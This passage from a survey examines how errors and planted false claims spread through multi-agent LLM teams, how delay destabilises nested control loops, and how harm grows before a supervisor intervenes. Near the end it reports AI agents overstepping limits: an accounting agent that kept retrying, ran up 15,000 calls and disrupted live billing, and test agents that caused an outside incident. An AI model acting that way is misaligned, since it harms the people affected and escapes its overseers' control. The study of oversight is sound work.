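The regression was better at ranking the types of team than at predicting success rates. It picked the best type in 87% of the configurations left out of the fit. But it picked the wrong type for all three newer models that Kim and colleagues tried on web research, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It predicted that the hybrid team would do best with each model, but a centralised or decentralised team did.

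The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, makes more modest claims. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark resemble one another, so a test that treats them as independent overstates the evidence. Two effects remained significant after a correction for this. The stronger one is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. Above a single-agent success rate of roughly 45%, extra agents are unlikely to improve results. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of a team in 94% of validation configurations on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, but the published version calls it "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Teams don't always help below the threshold either. Adding an orchestrator didn't improve results on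 web research or command-line tasks, even though single agents succeeded at only about a third of them.

The other surviving effect (p = 0.030) is that team types with a high trace-level factor lose more performance on tasks that a single agent does well. The evidence for this effect is weaker because it was not significant after a separate correction for testing 19 effects at once, and because any other property that ranks the five team types in a similar order could produce the same result.

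### Errors planted in a chain of work

Researchers can trace how an error spreads by planting it themselves. For *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) took five types of fault from a taxonomy published by Mert Cemri and colleagues in 2025. Cemri's group had studied more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 kinds under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Adding agents introduces the risk of misalignment between them, which can't occur in a single-agent system.

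Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through chains of three to seven arithmetic stages, in which each stage needed the previous stage's result. In each of 750 runs, they planted one fault near the start and counted how many later stages went wrong.

When a tool failed, the agent could see the failure and did the calculation by hand, and no later stage went wrong, however long the chain was. The other four faults were an ambiguous instruction, a corrupted context, conflicting results from subagents, and a premature action. None of these gave the agent a similar signal, and their average damage rose with every added stage.

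| Stages in the chain | Later stages exposed to the fault | Later stages that went wrong, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.80 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.63 |
| 7 | 5 | 4.67 |

At every length, the fault spoiled a little over 90% of the exposed stages, so the damage grows linearly, by about 0.93 stages for each stage added. Doubling the chain from three stages to six almost quadruples the damage because the number of exposed stages quadruples, from one to four.

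Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their design partly guarantees this pattern. When each stage calculates with the previous result, an undetected wrong number makes every later result wrong, and three of the four hidden faults always spread this way. The agent could recover only from the ambiguous instruction. In a separate set of runs, it guessed the intended operation and reached the right final answer 30% of the time. Retrying did not help with the other three faults, because the fault was still there and produced the same error again.

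The difference between visible and hidden faults held up better than the growth rate when the task or model changed. When Chen and colleagues presented the same calculation as a loan application passing through four roles, from intake officer to approval manager, recovery from tool failures fell to 70% and recovery from ambiguous instructions rose to 40%, but the three faults that always spread still ruined every run. On the arithmetic chain, a weaker Claude model (Haiku 4.5) and a stronger one (Opus 4.8) also recovered from every tool failure and almost never from those three faults.

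A chain can behave very differently when each agent's job is to improve the previous agent's answer. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) passed answers on ten subjects, including photosynthesis and black holes, through two or three agents. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. A scoring system split every answer into single claims, compared them with reference facts, had a language model judge them, and produced a hallucination score from zero to one.

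Here, the amplification factor is the last agent's score divided by the first agent's, so a factor below 1 means errors shrank. It was 0.84 for the 250 chains of two agents, where the score fell from 0.413 to 0.345, and 0.64 for the 250 chains of three, where it fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next and found that 55% were corrected or made less wrong and only 7% got worse.

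Part of the improvement came from the agents saying less. About 15% of the claims disappeared or were "corrected" even though they had been right. In the three-agent chains, factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9% even as the hallucination score improved.

Another part of the drop probably came from the choice of models. The average scores by model exactly match the scores by position because GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. The falling score therefore mixes the effect of revision with differences between the models. A separate test varied the order. When GPT-5.3 wrote last, it scored 0.33 on average, compared with 0.42 when it wrote first. Revising other models' answers thus seems to have reduced its score by about a fifth, a smaller improvement than the headline factor suggests.

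The two experiments also gave later agents different chances to notice a mistake. An agent revising an essay on photosynthesis can compare each claim with what it learned in training, but an agent that receives the number 47 from the previous stage has nothing to compare it with.

### Errors that start with the orchestrator

In a team where one agent, the orchestrator, directs the others, an error can spread much further if it starts with the orchestrator than if it starts with a subagent. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim in teams of this kind built on two frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph. When the claim started with the orchestrator, every agent adopted it. When it started with a subagent, it reached only 15.9% of the agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

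To describe how a false claim spreads, Xie and colleagues borrowed the mathematics of epidemics. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i currently accepts the claim. In each round, an agent that accepts it drops it with probability δ. An agent that reads the output of another agent that accepts the claim adopts it with probability β. The probability in the next round is

(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)],

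where the product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers those that newly adopt it.

When only a few agents have accepted the claim, it spreads if βρ is greater than δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly its connections feed back into one another. If every agent reads k others, ρ equals k, and the claim spreads if each agent holding it persuades others at a higher rate than agents drop it.

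When Xie and colleagues fitted this model to their experiments, β was between 0.37 and 0.92, depending on how the agents were connected, and δ was never above 0.025, so agents almost never dropped a false claim once they had used it. If each of five agents reads the other four, with β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025, the expected number of agents holding the claim grows about 2.5-fold in the first round. This exponential growth soon ends because there are only five agents to persuade.

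The growth is also over rounds of conversation, not over levels. In a strictly one-way chain, where no agent reads the output of a later one, ρ is zero, so the condition predicts no sustained growth, even though a false claim can still travel from one end to the other. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

In their main experiment, Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks they tested, every agent ended up relying on the notice. This happened even in some teams with a reviewer or quality-assurance agent.

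These results probably overstate how easily ordinary mistakes spread, because agents have good reason to trust their own instructions and the notice was plausible. When the researchers placed a plain false claim in an ordinary message, in most settings it rarely affected the final output.

The researchers also tested corrections at steps 2, 4 and 6, which came after an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated work. This average tends to rise with delay because it counts the rounds before the correction. The corrections also went to agents in different roles, so timing wasn't the only difference between them. The figures show how much work a late correction has to undo, but not that the remaining work becomes harder to repair.

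### What an orchestrator needs to filter errors

Kim and colleagues' classification of errors shows which mistakes an orchestrator tends to catch. The table gives the frequency of each type.

| Type of error | Single agent | Independent team | Decentralised team | Central orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
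| Drifting numbers | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Coordination failure | none | none | 3.2% | 1.8% |

An orchestrator can detect contradictions and omissions by comparing subagents' results, but it is less likely to detect rounding errors that have built up inside one subagent's calculation. More coordination doesn't always reduce errors. In hybrid teams, which had both an orchestrator and direct exchange between subagents, coordination failures rose to 12.4% and numerical drift rose to 26.4%, above the single agents' rate.

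To fix the hidden faults in *OrchestraBench*, an orchestrator would need information that the faulty stage did not supply. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a model that could inspect and correct the work. It recovered 67% of the runs with hidden faults when they also gave it the true value from before the fault, but 8% without that value, which was no better than having no added model. In a related test with seven-stage chains, the model with access to the true value cut the average number of spoiled stages from 4.6 to 0.8. A supervising loop can therefore effectively contain errors in a long chain if it has a reliable reference, such as a saved result that someone has already verified.

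A checker must also be able to block the false claims it finds. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message between agents into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, checks some of the rest, and sends false ones back for rewriting. In its strictest mode, the filter kept the planted claim out of the final output in 94% of runs. When the researchers kept the detection but removed the blocking, the rate fell to 3.1%, almost the same as the 2.2% they measured with no defence. The version without blocking still used almost five times as many tokens as no defence. The tests were demanding because many of the planted claims were worded persuasively.

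Filtering uses extra tokens even when it works. In its fastest mode, the filter used about 21,000 tokens for each usable result and kept 89% of runs clean. The strictest mode used about 58,000 tokens and kept 94% clean. Asking each agent to review its own work used only about 13,000 tokens, but kept just 32% of runs clean.

A filter can also block too much. AGrail, one of the alternatives Xie and colleagues tested, checks each message as a whole. It kept the planted claim out of 79% of final outputs, but only 11% of runs produced a usable result without the claim. Counting only the errors that got through would greatly overstate how well such a check works.

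An orchestrator can lose correct work in other ways. Chen and colleagues cite a test by Aaron Xuxiang Tian and colleagues (2025) in which several models answered difficult science questions. At least one model was right on 95.5% of the questions, but the orchestrated team was right on only 87.4%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that a system that chooses one of its members' answers can never do better than the share of questions that at least one member gets right. In Tian's test, the team fell 12.6 points short of a perfect score, and 4.5 of those points came from questions that every model got wrong. The team lost the other 8.1 points even though at least one model had the right answer.

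Dividing a task can remove the context that an agent needs to notice a problem. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* reports a benchmark of simulated Mars rover decisions in which separate agents handled telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning. The team of agents took longer and used more tokens than a single model that received the whole scenario, and showed no measurable advantage over it.

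Stronger subagents may help a team more than a stronger orchestrator. Kim and colleagues paired a strong and a weak model from the same company on web research tasks, then swapped their roles. With GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, the team succeeded on 19% of tasks when the stronger model was the orchestrator and on 21% when the subagents used it. The figures were 37% and 42% for two Claude models, and 18% and 23% for two Gemini models. With only 100 tasks, each difference could be due to chance, but all three favor stronger subagents. This may be because an error is easier to prevent where it starts than to find in a summary.

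### Does error grow faster than linearly with depth?

None of these experiments varied nesting depth, so none could show whether errors grow superlinearly with it. *OrchestraBench* counts the stages of a sequence, all carried out by one agent. *Hallucination Cascade* has up to three agents that rewrite an answer in turn, with none in charge of the others. The teams with an orchestrator, in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, have only two levels. No orchestrator in these experiments supervises other orchestrators, although some agent programs already allow this.

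The results suggest that tests of deeper hierarchies should check whether mistaken goals spread geometrically on the way down and subagents' errors shrink on the way up. Both would happen if orchestrators at every level behaved like the central agents in Xie and colleagues' tests. But an orchestrator in the middle may behave differently from one at the top. It might question its instructions, or trust them more because they came from above.

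Kim and colleagues found that work, not errors, grew superlinearly with the number of agents. Their fitted curve gives about 24 turns of reasoning for a team of three and 69 for a team of six, so doubling the team almost triples the turns. The curve is rough because it comes from averages for different types of team, and teams of three took between 11 and 26 turns depending on how they were organised. If the total budget is fixed, the extra turns leave each agent with less of it to do its own part well. In a separate test of team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with nine.

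Most of these tests also used short tasks and models that newer ones have overtaken. A budget of 4,800 tokens or a chain of seven sums is tiny compared with the 28.7-hour proof by 1,000 agents. Better models may introduce fewer errors into a team and may change which tasks are worth dividing. If the 45% threshold holds for them, teams will stop helping with many of these benchmark tasks. Teams could still help with tasks that a single agent usually fails, but those are likely to be longer and to need more handovers than anything these experiments measured.

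## When a slow loop steers a fast one: delay, speed ratio and instability

A supervising loop can create errors even when its logic is sound, because a correction that was right when the loop measured the problem may be wrong by the time it takes effect. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies feedback, gives exact conditions under which a late correction enlarges a deviation instead of removing it.

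### How a late correction enlarges a deviation

Suppose a controller has to keep a tank of water at a set temperature. Let x be the number of degrees by which the tank is too hot. The controller cools the tank in proportion to x, but its readings are T minutes old:

dx/dt = −K·x(t − T).

With a gain K of 0.5 per minute, the controller cools the tank by 5 degrees per minute when the reading is 10 degrees too hot. Without a delay, the cooling slows as the tank nears its target, so the temperature settles there without overshooting.

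Now suppose the readings are four minutes old, and the tank has been 10 degrees too hot for a while when the controller starts. The tank reaches its target after two minutes, but the readings still show 10 degrees too hot, so the cooling continues at the full rate. After four minutes, the tank is 10 degrees too cold and the readings are only starting to fall. The temperature bottoms out two minutes later at 15 degrees too cold, then swings back up to 21 degrees too hot. Each swing is about 38% larger than the one before. With a delay of two minutes, the same controller overshoots by 5 degrees, then by 2.4, and the swings die out.

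The boundary between the two cases is at K·T = π/2, or about 1.57. The lecture notes *Delay equations in biology* derive it from the case where a swing neither grows nor shrinks. In this equation, that is possible only if the delay is a quarter of the swing's period. At K = 0.5, the longest stable delay is just over three minutes, so the two-minute delay (K·T = 1) is stable and the four-minute delay (K·T = 2) is not.

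Doubling the delay from two to four minutes triples the first overshoot, so even the first swing grows faster than the delay. Past the boundary, the swings grow exponentially. In practice this growth stops, because heaters and valves have limits and few systems stay linear far from their target. *Delay equations in biology* gives the example of a population whose growth slows in response to past crowding. With K·T at 1.6, just over the boundary, the simulated population keeps rising and falling in a regular cycle rather than in ever-larger swings.

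A controller with a lower gain can tolerate a longer delay. With readings four minutes old, the swings die out if the gain is below 0.39 per minute, and the tank doesn't overshoot if the gain is below about 0.09. But at that lower gain, the deviation lasts much longer. In nested loops, if every level adds a minute to the age of the top loop's information, doubling the number of levels halves the strongest correction the top loop can safely make.

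### Why engineers make the inner loop several times faster

In cascade control, one controller sets the target for another. In an example from the textbook page *Cascade control*, an outer loop controls a pressure, flow or temperature by setting how far a valve should open, and an inner loop moves the valve stem to that position. If the valve sticks, the inner loop can correct it before the pressure, flow or temperature changes much. The second loop reduces error here because it corrects a disturbance that a single loop would detect only later.

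Nesting one loop inside another works only if the inner loop is fast enough. Otherwise the outer loop measures again before the inner loop has finished responding to the last command, detects that much of the deviation remains, and issues a further correction. The inner loop then carries out both commands, and the outer loop measures an overshoot and reverses its command too late. Control Global's *Cascade control recommendation tips* (2014) advises that if the inner loop is too slow, the outer loop must not change its commands faster than the inner loop can respond.

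Engineers compare loop speeds by time constant, which is the time a simple loop takes to complete 63% of a requested change. Skogestad's (2023) review of industrial practice, *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, recommends that the outer loop's time constant be at least four times the inner loop's, and preferably ten times. At a ratio of three or less, the loops typically begin to resonate. APMonitor's *Quiz on Feedforward and Cascade Control* says a ratio of three is acceptable but an inner loop only twice as fast is generally too slow, while the teaching sheet *Five Rules* recommends a ratio of five.

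Skogestad justifies the minimum of four in two ways. After four time constants, a simple inner loop has completed 98% of a change, so an outer loop that waits that long gets almost exactly what it asked for. The same number comes from a model of two simple loops, whose behaviour depends on the solutions of

τ₁τ₂s² + τ₁s + 1 = 0,

where τ₁ is the outer loop's time constant and τ₂ the inner loop's. The system oscillates if the solutions for s are complex numbers, which happens when τ₁/τ₂ is below four.

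In this model, two nested loops of equal speed overshoot by 16% but still settle. Three oscillate forever, and with four the swings grow, doubling in a little over two time constants. But if every loop is more than four times as fast as the one above it, the model doesn't oscillate at any depth, because all the solutions are then real and negative. Depth alone therefore doesn't cause instability in this model, which leaves out pure delays like the tank's.

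Singular perturbation theory, the mathematics of systems with a fast and a slow part, gives a more general guarantee. Suppose the inner loop settles exponentially for any fixed command, and the outer loop would be stable if the inner loop responded instantly. Under standard smoothness conditions, the combined system is then stable near its target as long as the speed ratio is large enough. Designers can tune each loop separately, and the error from treating the inner loop as instantaneous is roughly inversely proportional to the speed ratio. The theory doesn't supply one safe ratio for all systems, so engineers still rely on rules of thumb.

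A speed ratio that was safe at first can also shrink. If the inner loop slows to half its speed, a ratio of four falls to two, and the slower response acts as extra delay in the outer loop. A ratio of ten would fall only to five, which is why Skogestad prefers ten.

### Albus's hierarchy of speeds

James Albus, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, based a control architecture on separating the speeds of its loops. In *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (1991), he proposed that control bandwidth, roughly how fast a loop can respond, should fall about tenfold at each higher level. He applied this to a factory in *A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Systems Design* (1994). The times below are his illustrations, not measurements.

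| Level | Plans ahead for about | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | A day | Sorts orders into batches |
| Cell | An hour | Assigns batches to workstations |
| Workstation | 5 minutes | Coordinates a robot and a machine tool |
| Equipment | 30 seconds | Sequences one machine's movements |
| Elemental move | 3 seconds | Drills a hole |
| Primitive | 0.3 seconds | Plans a tool's path and acceleration |
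| Servo | 0.03 seconds | Drives the motors |

Each level makes a plan of about ten steps, and the level below breaks the first one or two steps into a finer plan. A level can revise its plan after about a tenth of the time the plan covers, so a workstation with a five-minute plan can change it every 30 seconds. By then, the machine below has had time to finish its current plan.

Albus and his colleagues put much of this into practice. A version from the early 1980s for automated manufacturing defined eight levels. They built six of them, and two workstations ran with five.

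### Misreading fast swings as slow ones

If an outer loop takes readings too rarely, they can show a trend that doesn't exist, an error engineers call aliasing. Suppose an inner loop swings from 10 units above its target to 10 units below it and back every ten minutes, and the outer loop takes a reading every nine minutes. If the first reading falls on a peak, the readings are 10, 8.1, 3.1, −3.1, −8.1 and −10. Each reading falls a tenth of a cycle earlier in the swing than the last, so they look like a steady decline over 45 minutes.

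The outer loop now signals an increase to counter a decline that never happened. The average was already on target, so the increase moves it away. The fast swing continues because nothing has corrected it.

To avoid aliasing, a loop must take more than two readings in each cycle of the fastest swing present, which here means more than one every five minutes. *Five Rules* advises process engineers to measure even more often, at intervals shorter than a fifth of the process's time constant or of the delay before it responds. A supervisor that is ten times slower than the loop beneath it can't measure that often if it takes only one reading per cycle of its own.

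The supervisor can use averages instead. In *The NIST Real-Time Control System (RCS)*, Albus has higher levels combine their sensor data over longer periods. In the example above, a ten-minute average would correctly show that the loop is on target. But it would describe the situation about five minutes ago, which adds delay, and it would hide the swing completely. A supervisor that needs to know about swings has to receive a separate measure of their size.

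Slow reviews in organisations can go wrong in a similar way. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) proposes running a company's AI agents in three loops. One checks the outcome of each action within seconds, one revises the agents' playbooks over days, and one reviews policy over weeks. The paper warns that the policy review "may institutionalize a transient", turning a passing fluctuation into a lasting rule. This warning is based on the proposed design rather than an observed case.

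### Raising the demand on a loop that is at its limit

Many controllers add up past errors and correct in proportion to the total, so even a small error eventually produces a response if it persists. This method, called integral action, works badly when the equipment is already at its limit, because the total keeps growing even though calling for a larger correction has no further effect.

Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, illustrate integrator windup by simulating a car on cruise control that meets a steep hill after 5 seconds. The car slows and the controller opens the throttle fully. Full throttle is only slightly more than the hill requires, so the car regains speed slowly while the controller keeps adding up the shortfall in speed. At 25 seconds the car is back at the set speed, but the accumulated shortfall still keeps the throttle command above what the engine can deliver,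 so the throttle stays fully open. The car goes well over the set speed and settles only at 40 seconds.

The accumulated demand grows linearly with time if the shortfall is constant. If the shortfall grows at a steady rate, doubling the time at the limit quadruples the accumulated demand. The controller must work off this excess before it responds normally again.

The usual remedy is to compare the command with what the equipment delivered and feed the difference back into the running total. In Åström and Murray's simulation, this eliminates the overshoot. In a nested system, the inner loop therefore has to report when it is at its limit. Suppose an orchestrator responds to slow progress by handing out more tasks while its subagents are fully occupied. Unless the subagents report that they are at capacity, the backlog grows, and they keep working through it after the need has passed.

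### Stable loops leave more time unsupervised

Separating the speeds of nested loops keeps them stable, but each added supervisor then checks less often than the one below it. If the innermost loop takes one second per cycle, every loop above it must take longer than a second.

| Supervisors above the inner loop | Top loop's cycle at a ratio of 4 | Top loop's cycle at a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
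| 1 | 4 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 3 | About 1 minute | About 17 minutes |
| 6 | About 68 minutes | About 12 days |

The top loop's cycle time grows geometrically with depth, and so does the time a fault can run if only the top loop can recognise it. Skogestad makes a similar point about cascade control, where a large speed ratio at every level "eats up" the available time. The harm the fault does in that time depends on how fast its damage grows.

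Speeding up the top supervisor can bring the loops back into conflict if it leads to corrections that are too frequent. The supervisor can safely take frequent readings as long as it waits for the inner loop to respond to each correction before issuing another. It can also stop the work at once, because a stop that stays in place can't set off a series of overcorrections.

Albus's hierarchy includes a shortcut of this kind. Every level checks each new reading for signs of an emergency and, if it finds any, starts a prepared recovery routine within one control cycle, before its planner has made a new plan. The shortcut handles only emergencies that the designers foresaw and that a level can recognise from its own data.

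*openJiuwen* (2026), a system for AI coding agents, also separates routine steering from closer checks. Its inner loop calls a model and its tools until the run ends. The outer loop decides whether to continue or retry only after that, so it can't interfere with a run in progress. Other code can observe or change the work at each model or tool call.

*A-CPES* (2026) describes how the speed of an AI agent in an electricity grid depends on how people supervise it. If a person approves every cycle, the agent works over hours to days, which suits day-ahead plans. If a person reviews its work only at checkpoints, the agent can adjust the output of power plants within minutes to hours. If the agent signs binding contracts with other parties, nobody can withdraw them, so people can only audit what it did.

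### How far control theory applies to AI agents

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that the software around a language model, not the model itself, determines whether an agent can correct its course. The paper defines "control lag" as the number of steps between detecting an anomaly and getting a correction to the model. Control lag is shorter than the intervention delay, which also includes the time before anyone detects the fault.

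The theory applies most directly when a language model only adjusts the settings of a conventional controller. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) gives conditions under which such a system stays within a band around its target. The controller must be stable with the right settings and tolerate disturbances, and the model's errors must have a known limit. The band widens as those errors grow and as the model updates the settings less often. A fast conventional loop can therefore compensate for a slow and somewhat unreliable model.

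Agents that reason, call tools and change their own plans are harder to analyse. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) treat stability as a budget, defined as the rate at which deviations would shrink if the agent changed nothing about how it works. Adapting its settings, revising its goals, switching methods and reorganising its workflow all use up part of this budget. Delay does too, and the delays for reasoning, tool calls and replanning add up.

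In Eslami and Yu's simulation, an agent switched between two controllers that were each stable on their own. With no delay, the paper's formula required an average of at least 1.30 seconds between switches, close to the simulated boundary of about 1.2 seconds. Under the formula, the required time grows faster than linearly with delay. A delay that uses up half the budget would double it, and one that uses up nine-tenths would multiply it by ten.

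However, the formula needs numbers that engineers can measure for a pump but can't easily obtain for a language model. How strongly an agent reacts to a correction may depend on the wording, the rest of its context and the model version. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that such limits may be hard to verify, and they tested their conditions on small systems of equations, not on language models. Their budget is also conservative, so a system that exceeds it may still be stable. If different agents control different parts of the budget, generally no single agent can check the total.

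The theory of the tank also assumes a near-linear response, in which a correction twice as strong has twice the effect. An instruction to an agent may have no effect, or make it abandon its whole approach. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) examines when a linear model still works. In its model, agents move their estimates towards those of their neighbours, while a verifier uses old information to pull them towards the truth. If the neighbours' pull is very weak, each correction must remove less than 62% of the measured error when the information is two rounds old, and less than 28% when it is five rounds old. As the delay grows, this limit approaches the π/2 rule for the tank. If messages between the agents are equally late, the neighbours' pull counts towards the same limit.

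Itkin then had groups of three language-model agents estimate the answers to eight numerical questions. A program that knew the answers told the agents how to correct their estimates, removing half of the measured error each time. When the program used current estimates, 0–4% of runs overshot the truth in both directions, depending on the model. When it used estimates five rounds old, 58–100% did. The result held for six models. Because the agents were told to follow the program, the experiment shows that language models can pass on the instability of a badly timed correction. It does not show that ordinary fact-checking creates instability.

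Delaying the feedback had no clear effect in ordinary fact-checking. Itkin gave one model 400 factual questions, with a verifier that commented either on the latest answers or on answers five rounds old. The share of wrong answers was 7.8% in both conditions on one set of questions, and 11.8% and 11.1% on the other. The delay didn't clearly change how much that share fluctuated either. One possible reason is that a factual answer is usually right or wrong, so a correction can't push it past the truth as it can a number. However, Itkin shows that having right-or-wrong answers doesn't by itself rule out oscillation if something keeps pushing the agents towards error.

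The assumption of fixed goals also fits organisations poorly. Unlike valves, employees can reinterpret their instructions. They may meet a sales target by neglecting other work, and their manager may then change the target. An AI agent that can rewrite its own goals creates a similar problem, because the outer loop may be correcting towards a target that the inner loop no longer uses. Eslami and Yu's budget covers changing goals only if they change slowly enough and stay within limits set in advance.

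## Harm done before a supervisor can act

Making each outer loop much slower than the one inside it keeps nested loops stable but gives faults more time to run. How long a fault runs depends on the intervention delay, which has three parts. Detection lasts from the start of the fault until a supervisor notices it. Decision includes finding the cause, choosing a response and getting any approval it needs. Execution lasts from the order to stop until the harm ends. If a user notices a runaway agent after 20 minutes, takes 8 minutes to work out which agent it is and needs 2 minutes to revoke its access, the intervention delay is 30 minutes.

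Adding a supervisor can shorten this delay. Suppose a supervisor has the same chance of noticing a fault every minute and takes 20 minutes on average. If two such supervisors work independently, the first to notice takes 10 minutes on average. But if that supervisor must then get a superior's consent, which takes another 10 minutes, the average delay is back to 20.

### How harm grows with the delay

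The table shows the total harm from three kinds of fault, in units of the harm each one does in its first ten minutes.

| Time until the stop | Damage rate stays constant | Damage rate rises steadily from zero | Damage rate doubles every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 60 minutes | 6 | 36 | 63 |
| 120 minutes | 12 | 144 | 4,095 |

Stopping at 60 minutes instead of 30 doubles the total harm if harm accrues at a constant rate, quadruples it if the rate rises steadily from zero, and multiplies it by nine if the rate doubles every 10 minutes.

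If damage starts at a rate r that grows exponentially at g per minute, the harm after a delay of D minutes is r(e^(gD) − 1)/g. When D is much shorter than the doubling time, this is close to rD, so the harm grows almost linearly with the delay. A supervisor who needs 30 minutes is therefore fast enough for a fault that doubles every day but far too slow for one that doubles every minute. The growth ends when nothing is left to damage, such as when an account is empty.

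Shortening the delay before a supervisor's intervention takes effect prevents a larger share of the harm when damage accelerates. Cutting a 60-minute delay to 50 minutes prevents a sixth of the harm if the rate of damage is constant, but about half if the rate doubles every 10 minutes. The reduction is the same whether the 10 minutes come from detection, decision or execution.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

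On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software kept sending unwanted orders to the stock market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to an incomplete software update. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router divided each incoming order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to trading venues. From 27 July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once activated it. Power Peg originally stopped once an order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted filled shares and didn't test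 whether Power Peg still worked. Any order that reached the eighth server with the flag set would now produce child orders without stopping.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These were the first warnings, and they gave staff almost an hour and a half to find the fault. But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

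When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were already filled, but that information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock in 80 of them and had sold about $3.15 billion of stock it did not own in the other 74.

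Senior staff at Knight noticed large positions building up almost as soon as the market opened. Most of the delay came from the decision stage. The account where the positions were accumulating also held trades from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly identify the source of the positions. The account had a $2 million limit, which the unwanted positions would have passed in under a second at their average pace. But Knight's main monitoring tool did not display limits, raise alarms or stop orders. When volume was high, it also fell behind and its reports became inaccurate.

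Knight left the router connected while its technology team looked for the cause. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so orders reaching those servers activated Power Peg too. If the orders were spread evenly, faulty servers went from receiving one in eight orders to receiving all of them. The mistake was understandable, since removing a recent update is a common response to a new fault. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders without a diagnosis, but Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to do so.

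Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, but the SEC gives only totals, which don't show whether the loss grew at a steady rate. The attempted repair and Knight's own effect on prices could both have made it accelerate. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. When a firm's buying pushes a price up, each further purchase costs more, so the loss can grow faster than the number of shares.

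Knight already had several layers of supervision. Its customer interface and order management system checked for erroneous orders, but only before orders reached the router, where this fault arose. In its compliance reviews, Knight listed its existing controls but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send erroneous orders. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. Whoever made that extra check would have had days to act instead of minutes.

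The regulator was the slowest loop. A rule requiring brokers to control such risks had applied since 2011, but the SEC first enforced it by fining Knight $12 million, more than fourteen months after the event (SEC, 2013). By then, the losses had pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013).

### Faults that outrun their warning signals

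An AI agent that reconciled anomalies in an accounting ledger caused a smaller loss of the same kind at a global financial-services provider. Churchill (2026) retells the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, drawing on *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking for help. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls to other software, which cost about $50,000. Because it could write directly to the billing databases, it also disrupted live transactions.

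Calls averaged more than four a second, at a little more than $3 each. If the pace was steady, each minute of delay added more than $800 to the bill. The disruption to customers may not have grown at a steady rate, and the published account doesn't quantify it.

Even a linear loss becomes large if the warning comes late. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud logs a call to an AI model within minutes, but the cost appears in billing data a day later. At the accounting agent's rate of spending, a supervisor who watched only the bill would learn of the fault after about $1.2 million had been spent, while one who watched the log could notice it in minutes. A budget limit meant to cut off access can also act late, because it takes effect only when Amazon next updates its budget figures. Someone with a stolen key can therefore keep spending for hours.

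In computer security, detection alone often takes days. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time intruders spent in a victim's systems rose from 11 days to 14. In cases of espionage and of North Korean IT workers hired under false identities, the median was 122 days.

A warning doesn't always lead to a prompt stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI staff first observed unintended behaviour by agents in a test about a month before an alert on 27 June 2026, after which they let the test continue. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents had caused an outside incident.

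### When cases arrive almost as fast as a supervisor can handle them

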